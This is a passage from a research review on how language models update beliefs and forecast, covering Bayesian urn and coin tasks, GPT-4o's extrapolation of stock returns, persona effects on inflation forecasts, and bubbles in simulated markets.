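In urn problems, a researcher can precisely set the strength of the evidence, meaning how much more likely a signal is under one hypothesis than under the other. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a game with a red urn and a blue urn. The prompt states the prior probability that the red urn was chosen and the colour of a chip drawn from the chosen urn. A simulated reporter then announces the colour of another chip, truthfully 80% of the time.

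Suppose that 70% of the chips in the red urn and 30% of those in the blue urn are red, and that the prior probability of the red urn is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Drawing a red chip multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, which raises the probability to 21%. A report of a red chip is weaker evidence, because the reporter may be wrong. If the reporter is right 80% of the time, the probability of such a report is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 under the red urn and 0.38 under the blue one, so the report multiplies the odds by only 1.63. The correct probability after both the chip and the report is 30%. A forecaster who treated the report as a second chip would answer 38%. However, the prompt in this game leaves out the reporter's reliability, so a model that answered 38% might have trusted the reporter.

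On classification problems with a stated prior, GPT-3.5 ignored the prior. GPT-4o came close to perfect Bayesian answers, and most of its errors were in the algebra. One of Bini and colleagues' ten questions about beliefs tests for base-rate neglect by asking for a probability. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered this question and the other nine rationally in most attempts, but Claude 3 Opus gave some answers to it that were neither rational nor typical of people.

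Asking for a new forecast after each piece of evidence can reveal errors that a single question would miss. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed 100 flips of a coin to seven Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models were not told the coin's bias and had to predict the next flip after each one. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models were better at distinguishing coins with different biases, but their forecasts often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. Some of the smaller models also gave visibly different forecasts when they received the same flips all at once.

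The overshooting may partly reflect how the question was asked. Samanta and colleagues offered heads and tails as multiple-choice answers and took the probability of each option as the model's belief. A model that believes heads has a 75% chance will be right most often if it always chooses heads, so it could give that option a probability near 100%. Asking for the probability itself avoids this problem, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) suggests that capable models answer such a question well. That study inferred each model's belief from many different responses, then tested how well the belief predicted the model's other answers. For the best models, one stated probability predicted those answers over 90% as well as the full set of responses did, but for weak models it did much worse.

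*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found the opposite error. All the pretrained models it tested changed their probabilities too little, so the direction of the error varies with the task. Larger models were more consistent with Bayes' rule, with a correlation of 0.91 between consistency and the logarithm of model size.

### Do models overreact to weak signals?

Augenblick and colleagues tested people with 16 signal strengths and found that they update their beliefs too much after weak signals and too little after strong ones. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* that language models also overreact to weak signals in card-drawing tasks, and cite Bini and colleagues for this. But the experiments Bini and colleagues list are sixteen psychology questions, the autoregressive forecasts and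 an investment task, and none of them varies the strength of a card signal in this way.

Better evidence comes from Akke and colleagues' own experiments, in which five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, searched for good chemical reactions, proteins and materials. The models saw a few results at a time from a very large set of possible experiments. Akke and colleagues used another language model to estimate the models' beliefs from their written reasoning. On every dataset they analysed, these beliefs moved more than a rational forecaster's would. The first batch of results moved beliefs about three times as far as a typical later batch. Liu's agents similarly overreacted, often finding a signal in returns that had none.

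Liu varied the strength of the signal in otherwise identical simulations, and the three commercial agents claimed success more often as the signal grew stronger. But even the strongest signal explained only 1% of the variance of returns, and Akke and colleagues did not compare signals of different strengths. It is therefore unclear whether models underreact to strong signals, as people do, or simply overreact in these tasks.

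### Reasoning models with a complete description

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) separates a model's ability to update its probabilities from the knowledge that updating requires. In its ProteinWorld task, a model must identify the class of an invented protein. The researchers fix the prior over the classes, generate random rules for how each class behaves in each experiment, and invent the terminology, so the model can't rely on knowledge of real proteins. The model chooses an experiment, sees the result and states a new probability for every class. A program applies Bayes' rule to the same prior and results to calculate the correct probabilities at every step.

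Without reasoning, models departed from Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the exact probabilities when a formula existed, and stayed consistent over more than ten results. In the harder version, which has no formula, models that could run code closely approximated the answer.

Models therefore don't always give recent evidence more weight than a stated fundamental. ProteinWorld makes the weighing unusually easy, however, because it gives the model both the prior and the rules that determine how much each result should count. A prompt with a base rate and five news stories provides only the prior, so the model has to judge how informative the stories are.

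### Text that contradicts the recent pattern

In numerical forecasting, the prompt may state the fundamental in words. Suppose a bakery has sold about 100 loaves a day for two months, and the prompt states that it will close tomorrow for repairs. The right forecast for tomorrow is 0, although the sales figures alone suggest 100. Similarly, if a power station has run steadily at 600 megawatts and the prompt states that one of its two equal units will be off next week, the forecast should be 300. In both cases the new fact replaces the recent pattern, so a forecast between the two would be wrong.

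*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that text is most valuable when it contains information that the past numbers do not, such as a policy announcement whose effects have not yet appeared. The survey also cites a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. A language model is only worth including in such a system if the text contains useful information and the model uses it. The natural test is to run the same forecast with and without the text.

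Akke and colleagues ran a test of this kind, though for choosing experiments rather than forecasting. They presented the same data with three different prompts. The first gave the full description of the chemistry. The second replaced the names of the ingredients with labels but kept their chemical properties, except for amino acids, which kept their names. The third hid the subject entirely and presented the options as arbitrary words such as "birch" and "Lamborghini".

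On average, the full description helped about as much as one extra batch of results (three to ten experiments, depending on the dataset), but this estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 2.6 batches. With the full description, the models beat the best statistical method on two of the seven datasets, but on some others they did worse than with no description. These results show that models are unreliable at using general background to make better choices. They are little evidence of whether models would miss an explicit fact, because background knowledge about chemistry is much less decisive than a notice that the bakery will close.

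### When copying is a good forecast

A model can forecast a series without using fundamentals by finding an earlier stretch that resembles the latest values and copying what came next. In the series 3, 5, 9, 4, 3, 5, 9, 4, 3, 5, the last two values also appeared together twice before, followed by 9 each time, so the forecast is 9. Language models are trained on many examples of such repetition, because names, phrases and tables recur in ordinary text.

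Copying an earlier pattern works well when the same conditions return and lead to nearly the same result, as they do in daily electricity demand and in many physical systems that follow fixed rules with little noise. A longer context helps because it is more likely to contain a close match. Copying can then be more accurate than a fitted equation of the wrong form, and it doesn't require understanding why the pattern repeats.

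In a noisy series, copying the value that followed an earlier match increases forecast error. In an AR(1) series, the value that followed a perfect match equals the best forecast plus an old random shock. The copied forecast includes that old shock and also misses the new one, which doubles the expected squared error. With the noise used in the autoregressive experiments, this error rises from 400 to 800 at every level of persistence. Averaging the values that followed four separate perfect matches would reduce it to 500.

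This form of copying makes each forecast poor, but the old shocks average zero over many forecasts. A regression would therefore still find the correct weight on the latest value, and so the true persistence. Repeating the latest value, by contrast, overstates persistence whenever the series returns to a mean.

For one set of simulations, Liu drew the random part of the returns from a limited pool of historical values, so short sequences recurred. Some of the forecasting models that the agents submitted were built to find earlier copies of the latest sequence and use them to predict the next return. This matching was a good strategy for those data, but real stock returns don't repeat like that. Matching also fails for the bakery, since its earlier sales don't include a closure.

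Akke and colleagues found a related tendency, which they call context-stickiness. The reasoning models they tested kept proposing experiments close to those already in the prompt. Of the statistical methods compared, only one stayed as close, and it works by changing a single ingredient of the best result so far. The models' written reasoning mentioned exploration in 92% of cases. Adding a one-sentence instruction to consider every candidate changed none of the measures of exploration.

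When the researchers hid the list of past results but kept a statistical tool trained on it, the agents chose much more uncertain candidates. Hiding the list had no reliable effect on their overall scores, perhaps because local search works well on some datasets. But the change in the agents' choices shows that raw data in the context can affect what a model chooses even when a tool still provides the same information.

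### One sentence about earlier research

The added sentence about earlier research in Liu's experiments was much less precise than the bias of a coin. Even so, the rate at which the agents claimed success differed by 29 to 53 percentage points between the sceptical and optimistic versions.

Both sentences affected how often the models claimed success. With neither sentence, Opus claimed success in 46% of samples, Sol in 38% and Terra in 68%. The sceptical sentence lowered these rates by 14, 19 and 34 percentage points, and the optimistic one raised them by 15, 21 and 19. The optimistic sentence also led to more claims of success in samples with no signal.

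Terra's results need a correction because the runs in which a model exploited recurring sequences were unevenly spread across the prompt versions. The optimistic version had 17 such runs, the version with neither sentence had 19, and the sceptical version had 5. After Liu recoded these runs in the way least favourable to an effect of wording, the optimistic and sceptical versions still differed by 42 points.

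A stated base rate can rationally have a large effect on an agent's verdict. In Liu's main experiment, the regression test detected 56% of the real signals at the strongest level and gave false alarms in 8% of samples without one. A positive test therefore multiplies the odds of a signal by 7, which should raise a 10% prior chance to 44% and a 50% prior chance to 88%. Liu's agents reported success exactly when their stated probability of beating the mean was at least 50%. An agent following that rule would give opposite verdicts in these two cases from the same data, even if it applied Bayes' rule perfectly.

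Neither sentence contained a number, so each agent had to supply its own. Any prompt that describes a base rate as "low" or a trend as "well supported" has the same ambiguity. A count, such as 4 successes in 40 attempts, would give the agent a usable prior and the researcher a benchmark for judging the result.

### Not knowing, not retrieving and underweighting

A model may follow the recent trend too closely because it doesn't know the fundamental. Gupta and colleagues' models expected heads 60% to 80% of the time, so they would have started from the wrong probability even if they had updated perfectly. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (2026) found that, because models' starting beliefs were poor, ways of getting them to update that seemed to rely on a learned heuristic often performed better on the final task than ways that gave nearly Bayesian results. Applying Bayes' rule exactly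 doesn't correct wrong input probabilities, so when a model doesn't know the base rate, the remedy is to state it in the prompt.

In other cases the model knows the fundamental, or could compute it, but does not retrieve it when forecasting. Poker is probably an example, since anyone who knows the rules can count the possible hands of each type. Ilanyan and Jain report in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* that Llama-3.1-70B gave "trash" hands a probability of only 17%, which they describe as severe base-rate neglect. Its beliefs were also slightly closer to a benchmark that ignored the opponent's actions than to one that used them, so it made poor use of both the base rate and the new evidence. Asking the model for the count before the forecast, or letting it compute the count with code, addresses the failure to retrieve the base rate.

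Underweighting is the hardest failure to correct by adding information, because the model can already give the right number. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) reports an investment experiment in which models saw an irrelevant image, chose between a safe and a risky asset, and separately estimated the probability that the risky asset was good. Models chose the risky asset 16.8 percentage points more often when the image was cheerful, but their probability estimates hardly changed and stayed close to the Bayesian answer.

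Samanta and colleagues found a similar gap with film ratings. Their prompt described four types of viewer by their average ratings. Larger models were better at identifying a viewer's type from past ratings, but they did not reliably predict the next rating any better. The models fell short of a Bayesian benchmark, partly because the benchmark used more detailed information than the prompt contained. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in the early rounds of games, models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs did.

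A researcher can separate the three failures by changing the prompt in steps. If the model can't give the fundamental when prompted for it directly, it lacks that information. If it gives the right value and its forecast improves after it has written that value down, the problem was retrieval. If the correct value is in the context and the forecast still follows the recent run, the model is underweighting the fundamental. The same steps work for company accounts in a stock forecast or a base rate in a question about an event, provided the researcher can say how much weight the fundamental deserves.

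## Forecasts of real stock returns and inflation

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) compared a model's forecasts of real stock returns with the actual returns, with people's forecasts, and with the same model's forecasts under a different prompt. They found that GPT-4o ranked stocks almost entirely by their latest week's return, which was nearly useless for predicting the next week's.

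### What a fundamental is for a return

The return on a stock is the change in its price plus any dividend, as a percentage of the starting price. If traders expect a stock to do well, they buy it now, and the price rises until little of the expected gain is left. A company's profits may therefore justify its current price without indicating whether the price will rise next week. The predictable part of the return is mostly the average that investors earn for taking risk, which is small compared with the random changes in price.

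In one of Chen and colleagues' samples, the average monthly return was 1.12% and the standard deviation was 11.17 percentage points. A ten-year average of such monthly returns has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, almost as large as the mean it estimates. Twelve weekly returns provide almost no evidence about which of ten stocks has the highest mean return, so the best forecast rates all ten almost equally.

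Recent returns contain a little information about future returns. Since 1990, economists have documented that stocks that did well over a week or a month tend to do slightly worse in the next one. The right persistence to assume in a forecast is therefore near zero and perhaps slightly negative. People and models both made poor forecasts of simulated series with persistence in this range.

### Ranking ten stocks

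Forcerank was a website that ran weekly contests in which people ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the next week. Chen and colleagues used 1,283 contests from 2016 and 2017, with 1,757 entrants and 200 stocks. For each contest, they gave GPT-4o a table of the ten stocks' returns over the previous 12 weeks and asked it to rank them. They left out the companies' names to limit lookahead bias. GPT-4o extrapolated about as strongly in contests they built from returns after its training data ended as it did in the original contests.

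They then regressed the rankings (10 is the best) on the 12 past returns. The table shows the effect of one extra percentage point of return in each of the four most recent weeks. The last column gives the effect on the stock's actual return in the following week.

| Week of the extra return | People's ranking | GPT-4o's ranking | Actual return next week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | +0.13 places | +0.39 places | +0.01 points (not significant) |
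| One week earlier | +0.02 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Two weeks earlier | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Three weeks earlier | +0.03 | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.03 |

GPT-4o responded three times as strongly as people to the latest week and hardly at all to earlier weeks. Chen and colleagues also ran the regression with each stock's past weekly ranks instead of its returns. A stock that ranked one place higher in the latest week was 0.30 places higher in people's forecasts and 0.91 places higher in GPT-4o's, which nearly copied that week's ranking.

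To summarise the pattern, the researchers fitted a decay model:

rank = 5.5 + λ1 × (weighted average of past returns)

Here 5.5 is the average rank, and λ1 (lambda) measures how strongly the ranking responds to past returns overall. λ2 sets how quickly the weights fall for earlier weeks, with each week getting λ2 times the weight of the week after it. λ2 was 0.28 for people and 0.07 for GPT-4o, so the latest week got 72% of the weight in people's rankings and 93% in GPT-4o's. A forecaster who thought each stock had its own fixed mean return would rank the stocks by their 12-week averages, giving each week about 8% of the weight.

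Chen and colleagues measure extrapolation as λ1 × (1 − λ2), which was 12.19 for people and 38.03 for GPT-4o. Since 1 − λ2 is the latest week's share of the weight, this product is close to the effect of the latest return alone. Returns in the regressions are fractions, so 38.03 means 0.38 places per percentage point, in line with the first row of the table.

These figures don't mean that GPT-4o was three times as irrational as the entrants, because it had only past returns to use, while the entrants also knew the companies' names and could read the news. Past returns explained only 4% of the variation in the entrants' rankings. The contest also required forecasters to rank the stocks even if they expected equal returns. A model that expected last week's best stock to gain an extra 5% would rank it in the same place as a model that expected an extra 0.001%. The results therefore show which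 information GPT-4o used, but not how large a difference in returns it expected. GPT-4o reported an average confidence of 73% in its rankings, but taking that confidence into account did not make them more accurate.

Following the latest week's returns did little harm, because the reversal in actual returns came from the three weeks before it, to which GPT-4o gave little weight. Returns from five and six weeks before the latest had positive effects. Chen and colleagues tested the forecasts by separating the part that the decay model explains from the rest. Before they adjusted for company characteristics such as size, the extrapolated part had no significant relation to the next week's returns. After the adjustment, each extra place in the ranking predicted a return about 0.01 percentage points a day lower, which was significant only at the 10% level. With 24 weeks of data in the prompt,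 the effect was slightly larger and significant at the 5% level. The extrapolated part of the forecasts was therefore wrong about the direction of returns, but GPT-4o was mostly following noise.

### New labels, company accounts and charts

Chen and colleagues next gave GPT-4o the same figures but described them as quarterly changes in companies' cash flows. The coefficient on the latest figure was 39.49, compared with 38.84 when the prompt called them returns, so GPT-4o treated two quite different quantities in much the same way. Its response wasn't necessarily wrong for cash flows, because the prompt asked for a ranking by cash flow, and a company whose cash flow has just risen may well have more of it next quarter.

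Adding company accounts to the prompt (revenue, profit margins, debt and the price-to-earnings ratio) reduced the coefficient only to 36.23. Accounts are a weak guide to one week's return, so giving them little weight was reasonable, but GPT-4o mistakenly kept treating the latest week as a strong guide.

Charts made a much larger difference. When GPT-4o received a 12-week price chart for each stock instead of a table, the coefficient on the latest week fell to 6.29 and the weights declined gradually over earlier weeks. This fits the suspicion that a list of numbers makes its last entry unusually prominent. However, past returns explained only 2% of the variation in these rankings, so GPT-4o may have responded to some other feature of the charts or ranked the stocks erratically.

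The type of chart also affected the forecasts. In a separate test, GPT-4o forecast the next month's return from 12 months of history. Its forecasts were above the historical mean when it was given bar charts of returns and below the mean when it was given line charts of prices. The difference was 1.76 percentage points a month, more than the average monthly return.

### The market as a whole

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o twelve monthly returns on the S&P 500 and asked whether the market would rise, stay the same or fall over the next six months. They scored these answers as 1, 0 and −1. Across 438 months from 1987 to 2024, the coefficient on the latest month's return was 9.17, so one extra percentage point raised the score by about 0.09. In a survey of American individual investors scored on the same scale, an extra percentage point raised the score by 0.014. None of the twelve returns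 significantly predicted what the market did next.

Forecasts can reasonably rise somewhat after good months, since a forecaster who knew only these twelve returns would use them to estimate the market's mean. But that forecaster would weight every month equally, whereas GPT-4o gave the latest month over four times the weight of the earliest.

The researchers then replaced the real returns with simulated AR(1) series whose persistence, or autocorrelation (rho), ranged from −0.9 to 0.9. When rho is negative, a good month tends to be followed by a bad one. If the mean is known, an extra percentage point in the latest month should change the expected total over the next six months by rho + rho^2 + … + rho^6 percentage points. The table compares this sum with GPT-4o's coefficients.

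| Autocorrelation | Justified change in the six-month total (percentage points) | GPT-4o's coefficient on the latest month |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | −0.2 | 5.9 |
| −0.6 | −0.4 | 6.3 |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | 6.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 0.3 | +0.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | +1.4 | 6.5 |
| 0.9 | +4.2 | 6.6 |

The two columns use different units, but GPT-4o's coefficient should have been far higher in the bottom row than in the others, and it barely moved. Extrapolation was stronger for less persistent series only relative to the justified response, which shrank while GPT-4o's response stayed about the same. Twelve months are too few to distinguish an autocorrelation of 0 from one of 0.3. But a series with an autocorrelation of −0.9 visibly alternates between good and bad months, and GPT-4o still gave the latest month the most weight.

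### Prompts and other models

Chen and colleagues tried four additions to the prompt about the S&P 500. The last one summarised a 2014 paper by the economists Greenwood and Shleifer, which found that investors expect recent returns to continue and are usually wrong. It also included an instruction to consider whether the recent pattern was likely to reverse or persist. The table lists the sum of the twelve monthly coefficients for each prompt to show whether the prompt changed the balance between recent and older returns.

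| Addition to the prompt | Coefficient on the latest month | Sum over twelve months | Latest month's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.17 | 40.2 | 23% |
| Think step by step | 9.06 | 37.2 | 24% |
| Consider an appropriate model | 7.61 | 37.6 | 20% |
| Avoid human biases | 9.65 | 32.7 | 29% |
| Summary of the 2014 paper | 6.21 | 30.7 | 20% |

The summary reduced the coefficient on the latest month by about a third, the best result of the four. The latest month's share of the response hardly changed, so most of that reduction came from a weaker response to the whole year. The general warning about human biases increased the latest month's share.

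The same question produced similar results with other models. The coefficient on the latest month was 8.94 for OpenAI's o1-preview, 10.64 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro reason before they answer, so reasoning alone did not remove the bias. These models date from 2024 or 2025, but Liu's 2026 agents also saw signals in returns that contained none.

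### Ranges that miss large gains

A forecaster can estimate how widely a stock's return may vary even without being able to predict the return itself. Chen and colleagues randomly selected 500 cases from 1926 to 2023, each covering one stock in one month. For each case, they gave GPT-4o up to ten years of the stock's earlier monthly returns and asked for the next month's expected return and its 10th and 90th percentiles, which form an 80% interval.

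The actual return fell inside GPT-4o's interval 69% of the time, compared with 78% for a simple rule that used the 10th and 90th percentiles of the stock's past returns. GPT-4o's lower limits were about right, averaging −10.8% compared with −10.7% in the historical data. Its upper limits were too low, averaging 10.3% compared with 14.1%, so large gains exceeded them too often.

It is unclear how large this problem is. In the first version of their paper, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) used 10,000 cases and found that 76.9% of outcomes fell inside GPT-4o's intervals, only about 2 percentage points less than for the historical rule's intervals. Both did much better than American chief financial officers, whose 80% intervals for the stock market contained 36% of outcomes in an earlier study.

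The expected returns were too high, averaging 2.00% a month when the historical returns in the prompts averaged 1.38%. The excess was greatest for stocks with low historical means. When asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, GPT-4o gave forecasts that averaged 4.11%, which compounds to about 62% a year. Monthly noise largely cancels out over ten years, so the fundamental should dominate the forecast, but GPT-4o's forecasts were even further from it. Too much weight on the latest return can't explain this error, because the model's estimate of a normal return was itself wrong.

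### Statistical error or imitation

Chen and colleagues attribute the extrapolation to the human writing in the training data. When they asked GPT-4o to explain its market forecasts, it mostly cited recent gains and upward momentum, as market commentators often do. Yet it could list extrapolation among investors' common biases and summarise the evidence that returns reverse. About two thirds of the effect remained even when the prompt included this research and the model didn't have to recall it, which suggests that GPT-4o gave too little weight to what it knew.

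But GPT-4o lacks two other habits of investors that it should share if it were imitating them. People in the Forcerank contests reacted more strongly to losses in the latest week than to gains, while GPT-4o reacted slightly more to gains. In an earlier experiment, people were more optimistic after seeing price charts than return charts, the reverse of GPT-4o's pattern. A general tendency to stay close to the last number in a list would explain the stock rankings without any reference to finance, and would also fit Qwen3-32B's forecasts of simulated series. GPT-4o's explanations are weak evidence against this, because a model can write a plausible reason for an answer it reached another way.

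The cash-flow label can't show whether the habit comes from financial writing, since business journalists describe cash flows in terms of trends too. A better test would present the same figures as something with no trend, such as the results of dice rolls. The habit should then weaken if it comes from financial writing and persist if it is a general response to lists of numbers. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a summary of a talk that Green gave in January 2026, an effective remedy probably requires changes to the model itself, such as fine-tuning.

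### Judging whether a price has moved too far

News offers a different kind of fundamental, the amount an event should change a company's value. Suppose a stock rises by 5% after an announcement. The rise should continue if the announcement justifies an 8% increase, and partly reverse if it justifies only 2%. A model that read the news well enough might be able to tell these cases apart.

Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, tested this on S&P 500 companies from January to July 2026. They pre-registered the test, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the outcomes. They used decision models, which are language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Their main model was Laya-Fin, which they had fine-tuned on earlier news and returns, and they compared it with commercial models such as d1-ultra.

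After each day's close, the researchers estimated this equation:

next week's move = a + b × N + c × G + noise

N is the move the model expected from the news without seeing the price, and G is the stock's actual move that day. All moves exclude those of the market and the company's sector. b should be positive if investors underreact to news, and c should be negative if they overreact to price changes that the news doesn't explain.

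Across 17,188 cases, b was −0.044 for Laya-Fin and −0.076 for d1-ultra. The estimates of c were −0.015 and −0.011, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The models' individual judgements were no better. In 5,021 cases, d1-ultra's estimates implied that the market had underreacted to the news. On average, prices in these cases had moved against the news and had still not caught up with it 20 trading days later.

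This failure doesn't prove that the models misread the news. If investors overreact as often as they underreact, and their mistakes leave no visible trace, even a perfect reader would find nothing to predict. The commercial models did judge the direction of news with some skill. Their readings before the market opened had a rank correlation of about 0.075 with the price change from the previous close to the open, but almost none with the change after the open. The opening price therefore already reflected what these models could detect in the news. Laya-Fin's readings of a whole day's news explained only 0.25% of the variance in a stock's own daily moves, and d1-ultra's explained 0.82%.

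Two smaller results show more directly how a recent trend affects a model's judgement. When the models were given the day's price move along with the news, their reading of the news shifted towards the move, so the researchers took N from readings made without it. If someone tells a model how much a price rose and asks whether the rise was justified, the size of the rise may therefore influence the answer. An exploratory analysis also examined how the models revised their forecasts after the first half hour of trading. Laya-Fin's revisions had a slight negative correlation (−0.036) with the rest of the day's move, as they would if it had overreacted to the first half hour. Dehkordi and colleagues call this weak evidence because they had examined many statistics.

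### Which past counts as normal

Inflation is more persistent than stock returns, and central banks try to keep it near a target, so a long-run mean is a more useful guide. But the mean has differed greatly between periods, so a forecaster has to decide which period is relevant. US consumer prices rose at an average annualised rate of 6.93% in 2021, after decades of mostly low inflation, and almost every professional forecaster had expected much less.

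*Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) uses a simple statistical model closely related to the AR(1) to show how much an inflation forecast depends on the years used to estimate the long-run mean. Fitting the model to data from 1960 to 2020 gives a mean of about 3.5% and a forecast of 3.52% for 2021. Fitting it to 1973–1980, a period of oil shocks and high inflation, gives a mean of about 8% and a forecast of 6.19%. The right period is easier to pick in hindsight, but a forecaster can weigh trend and mean correctly and still fail because the mean comes from the wrong years.

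Stevanović then tested whether an invented career would change which years a language model relied on. Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o received the same file of US economic data and one of three roles. The experienced economist had worked since the early 1970s and remembered the oil embargo and the high inflation that followed. The young economist had started in the mid-2000s and had known only low inflation. The third role was neutral and had no biography. Each model ran five times for each role at each of four dates in 2021, using the data available at that date, which produced 120 forecasts in all.

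The table shows the average forecasts of 2021 inflation at three of these dates. The final column, calculated from the others, leaves out the months for which the file already contained actual figures.

| Data available in | Experienced | Young | Gap for the full year (points) | Gap for the months still to forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| April | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 | 2.3 |
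| October | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 | 1.5 |

Stevanović interprets the shrinking gap between the full-year forecasts as learning, with the young economist catching up as evidence of high inflation arrives. But by October both roles' averages included the same nine months of actual figures, so they could differ only on the remaining three months. For those months, the gap was about as large as it had been in January. The data had raised both forecasts but had not brought the two roles' views of normal inflation closer together.

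Both roles also expected inflation to fall back too quickly. In October the young economist forecast 3.5% for December and the experienced one 5.2%, but the actual figure was 8.26%. GPT-4o had followed the latest stock return too closely, while these inflation forecasts relied too much on a return to normal, so extrapolation is not the only way a model can go wrong with real data. Monthly inflation was erratic and had been only 3.41% in August, so one unusual year can't show that the forecasts were unreasonable when the models made them.

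In their written explanations, the two roles interpreted the same facts differently. The experienced economist took the 25% growth in the money supply as a strong sign of inflation and compared 2021 with 1972–1974. The young economist dismissed it because rapid money growth had not led to inflation after 2008, and compared 2021 with 2010–2012. The neutral version's forecasts were between the other two at every date, so the inflation rate it treated as normal was higher than the one the young economist took from recent decades but lower than the experienced economist's.

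Older people likewise expected more inflation than younger people in 2021. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the gap between respondents over 60 and those under 40 reached nearly 2 percentage points. Changing a paragraph of invented biography shifted the language models' forecasts by a similar amount. The models' training data included the outcome, but Stevanović assumes that this affected every role equally and so did not change the gap.

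The wording of the prompts may have produced some of the gap. The young economist's prompt included the statement that the economist's "baseline view of inflation is anchored" to the low and stable inflation of the previous two decades. A model that followed this instruction would forecast low inflation even if it inferred nothing from the biography. In a cleaner experiment, the prompts would give only the years of each career, and the model would have to infer what the economist would consider normal.

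## Simulated markets where the true value can be computed

Forecasters can disagree about the fundamentals behind real-world returns and inflation. In a simulated market, the researcher sets the asset's dividend and the interest rate. If the prompt states both, a model can calculate the asset's true value even when the price moves away from it. The price also depends on participants' forecasts or orders, so a model that follows a trend helps determine the prices it is shown next.

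Because of this feedback, the best forecast of the asset's price can differ from its value. An asset worth 60 will sell for nearly 100 if enough participants expect it to.

### A price made of forecasts

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put language models into a market that Cars Hommes and colleagues had run with people in 2008. Six participants each advise a pension fund, and their only task is to forecast a stock's price over 50 periods. The stock pays an average dividend of 3 per period, and a bank account pays 5% interest. The stock is therefore worth 3/0.05 = 60, because 60 in the bank would also earn 3 per period. The prompt includes the dividend and the interest rate, but the model has to calculate the value itself.

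The forecasts determine the price:

price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

The prompt does not include this equation, but it explains that higher forecasts lead the funds to buy more stock. If all six participants forecast 60, the price is 60. If all six forecast 100, the price is 98.1. If the price stays at 98.1, a forecast of 100 misses it by only 1.9, even though 100 is 40 above the stock's true value. Participants earn up to 1,300 points per period for accuracy and nothing if they miss by 7 or more, so a shared forecast of 100 would earn each of them about 1,204 points.

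The market therefore corrects a shared error very slowly. If everyone forecast the latest price they had seen, the price would be an autoregressive series with a mean of 60 and a persistence of 0.95, so 95% of its distance from 60 would remain in the next period.

Whether the price settles or diverges depends on how strongly participants extrapolate. They must forecast the next price before they see the current one, so the latest price they know is two periods before the one they are forecasting. Someone who continues a straight line through the last two known prices therefore adds the latest change twice. The table shows the prices the equation produces, starting from 60 and 62, if all six participants add the change twice and if they all add it only once.

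| Period | Price if forecasts add the latest change once | Price if forecasts add it twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 62 | 62 |
| 4 | 65.4 | 72.5 |
| 6 | 67.4 | 107.2 |
| 8 | 67.9 | 220.3 |
| 10 | 66.9 | 586.3 |

With the weaker rule, the price peaks near 68 and then falls back towards 60. With the stronger one, forecasts pass 1,000 in the following period. The experiment rejects any forecast above 1,000, but participants learn of this limit only when they try to exceed it.

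Everyone's forecasts can be correct even when the price is far above 60. If the price is 100 and everyone expects 102, the equation gives (102 + 3)/1.05 = 100, which matches today's price. The forecasts stay correct as long as the distance from 60 grows by exactly 5% per period and everyone expects it to. Economists call this a rational bubble. It can't continue once participants know about the limit, and a bubble that grows much faster than 5% suggests extrapolation instead.

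### Fifteen models in the same market

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models, filling each market with six copies of the same model and repeating it 6 to 20 times. They counted a bubble if the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row. They also tested each copy's forecasts for bias by regressing the actual prices on them, which gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 if the forecasts are unbiased. The table converts their measures of overpricing into prices and includes the six human markets from 2008.

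| Model | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Average peak price | Forecasters with a detectable bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% | 430 | 913 | 83% |
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 425 | 954 | 95% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 255 | 919 | 75% |
| Humans | 83% | 204 | 790 | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 187 | 428 | 40% |
| o3 | 100% | 145 | 810 | 22% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0% | 76 | 95 | 100% |
| OLMO-Instruct | 0% | 68 | 77 | 95% |
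| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 65 | 78 | 98% |
| R1-Qwen | 0% | 65 | 73 | 79% |
| R1-Llama | 0% | 61 | 67 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 60 | 66 | 81% |
| Gemma | 0% | 58 | 61 | 94% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 | 61 | 25% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0% | 60 | 60 | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0% | 60 | 60 | 0% |

Five models formed bubbles, four of them in every run. Qwen3-32B formed bubbles in 40% of its runs and settled on 60 in some of the others. Gao and colleagues had found that Qwen3-32B overreacted to simulated series at every level of persistence, so its tendency to extrapolate did not always carry over to a market whose true value could be computed.

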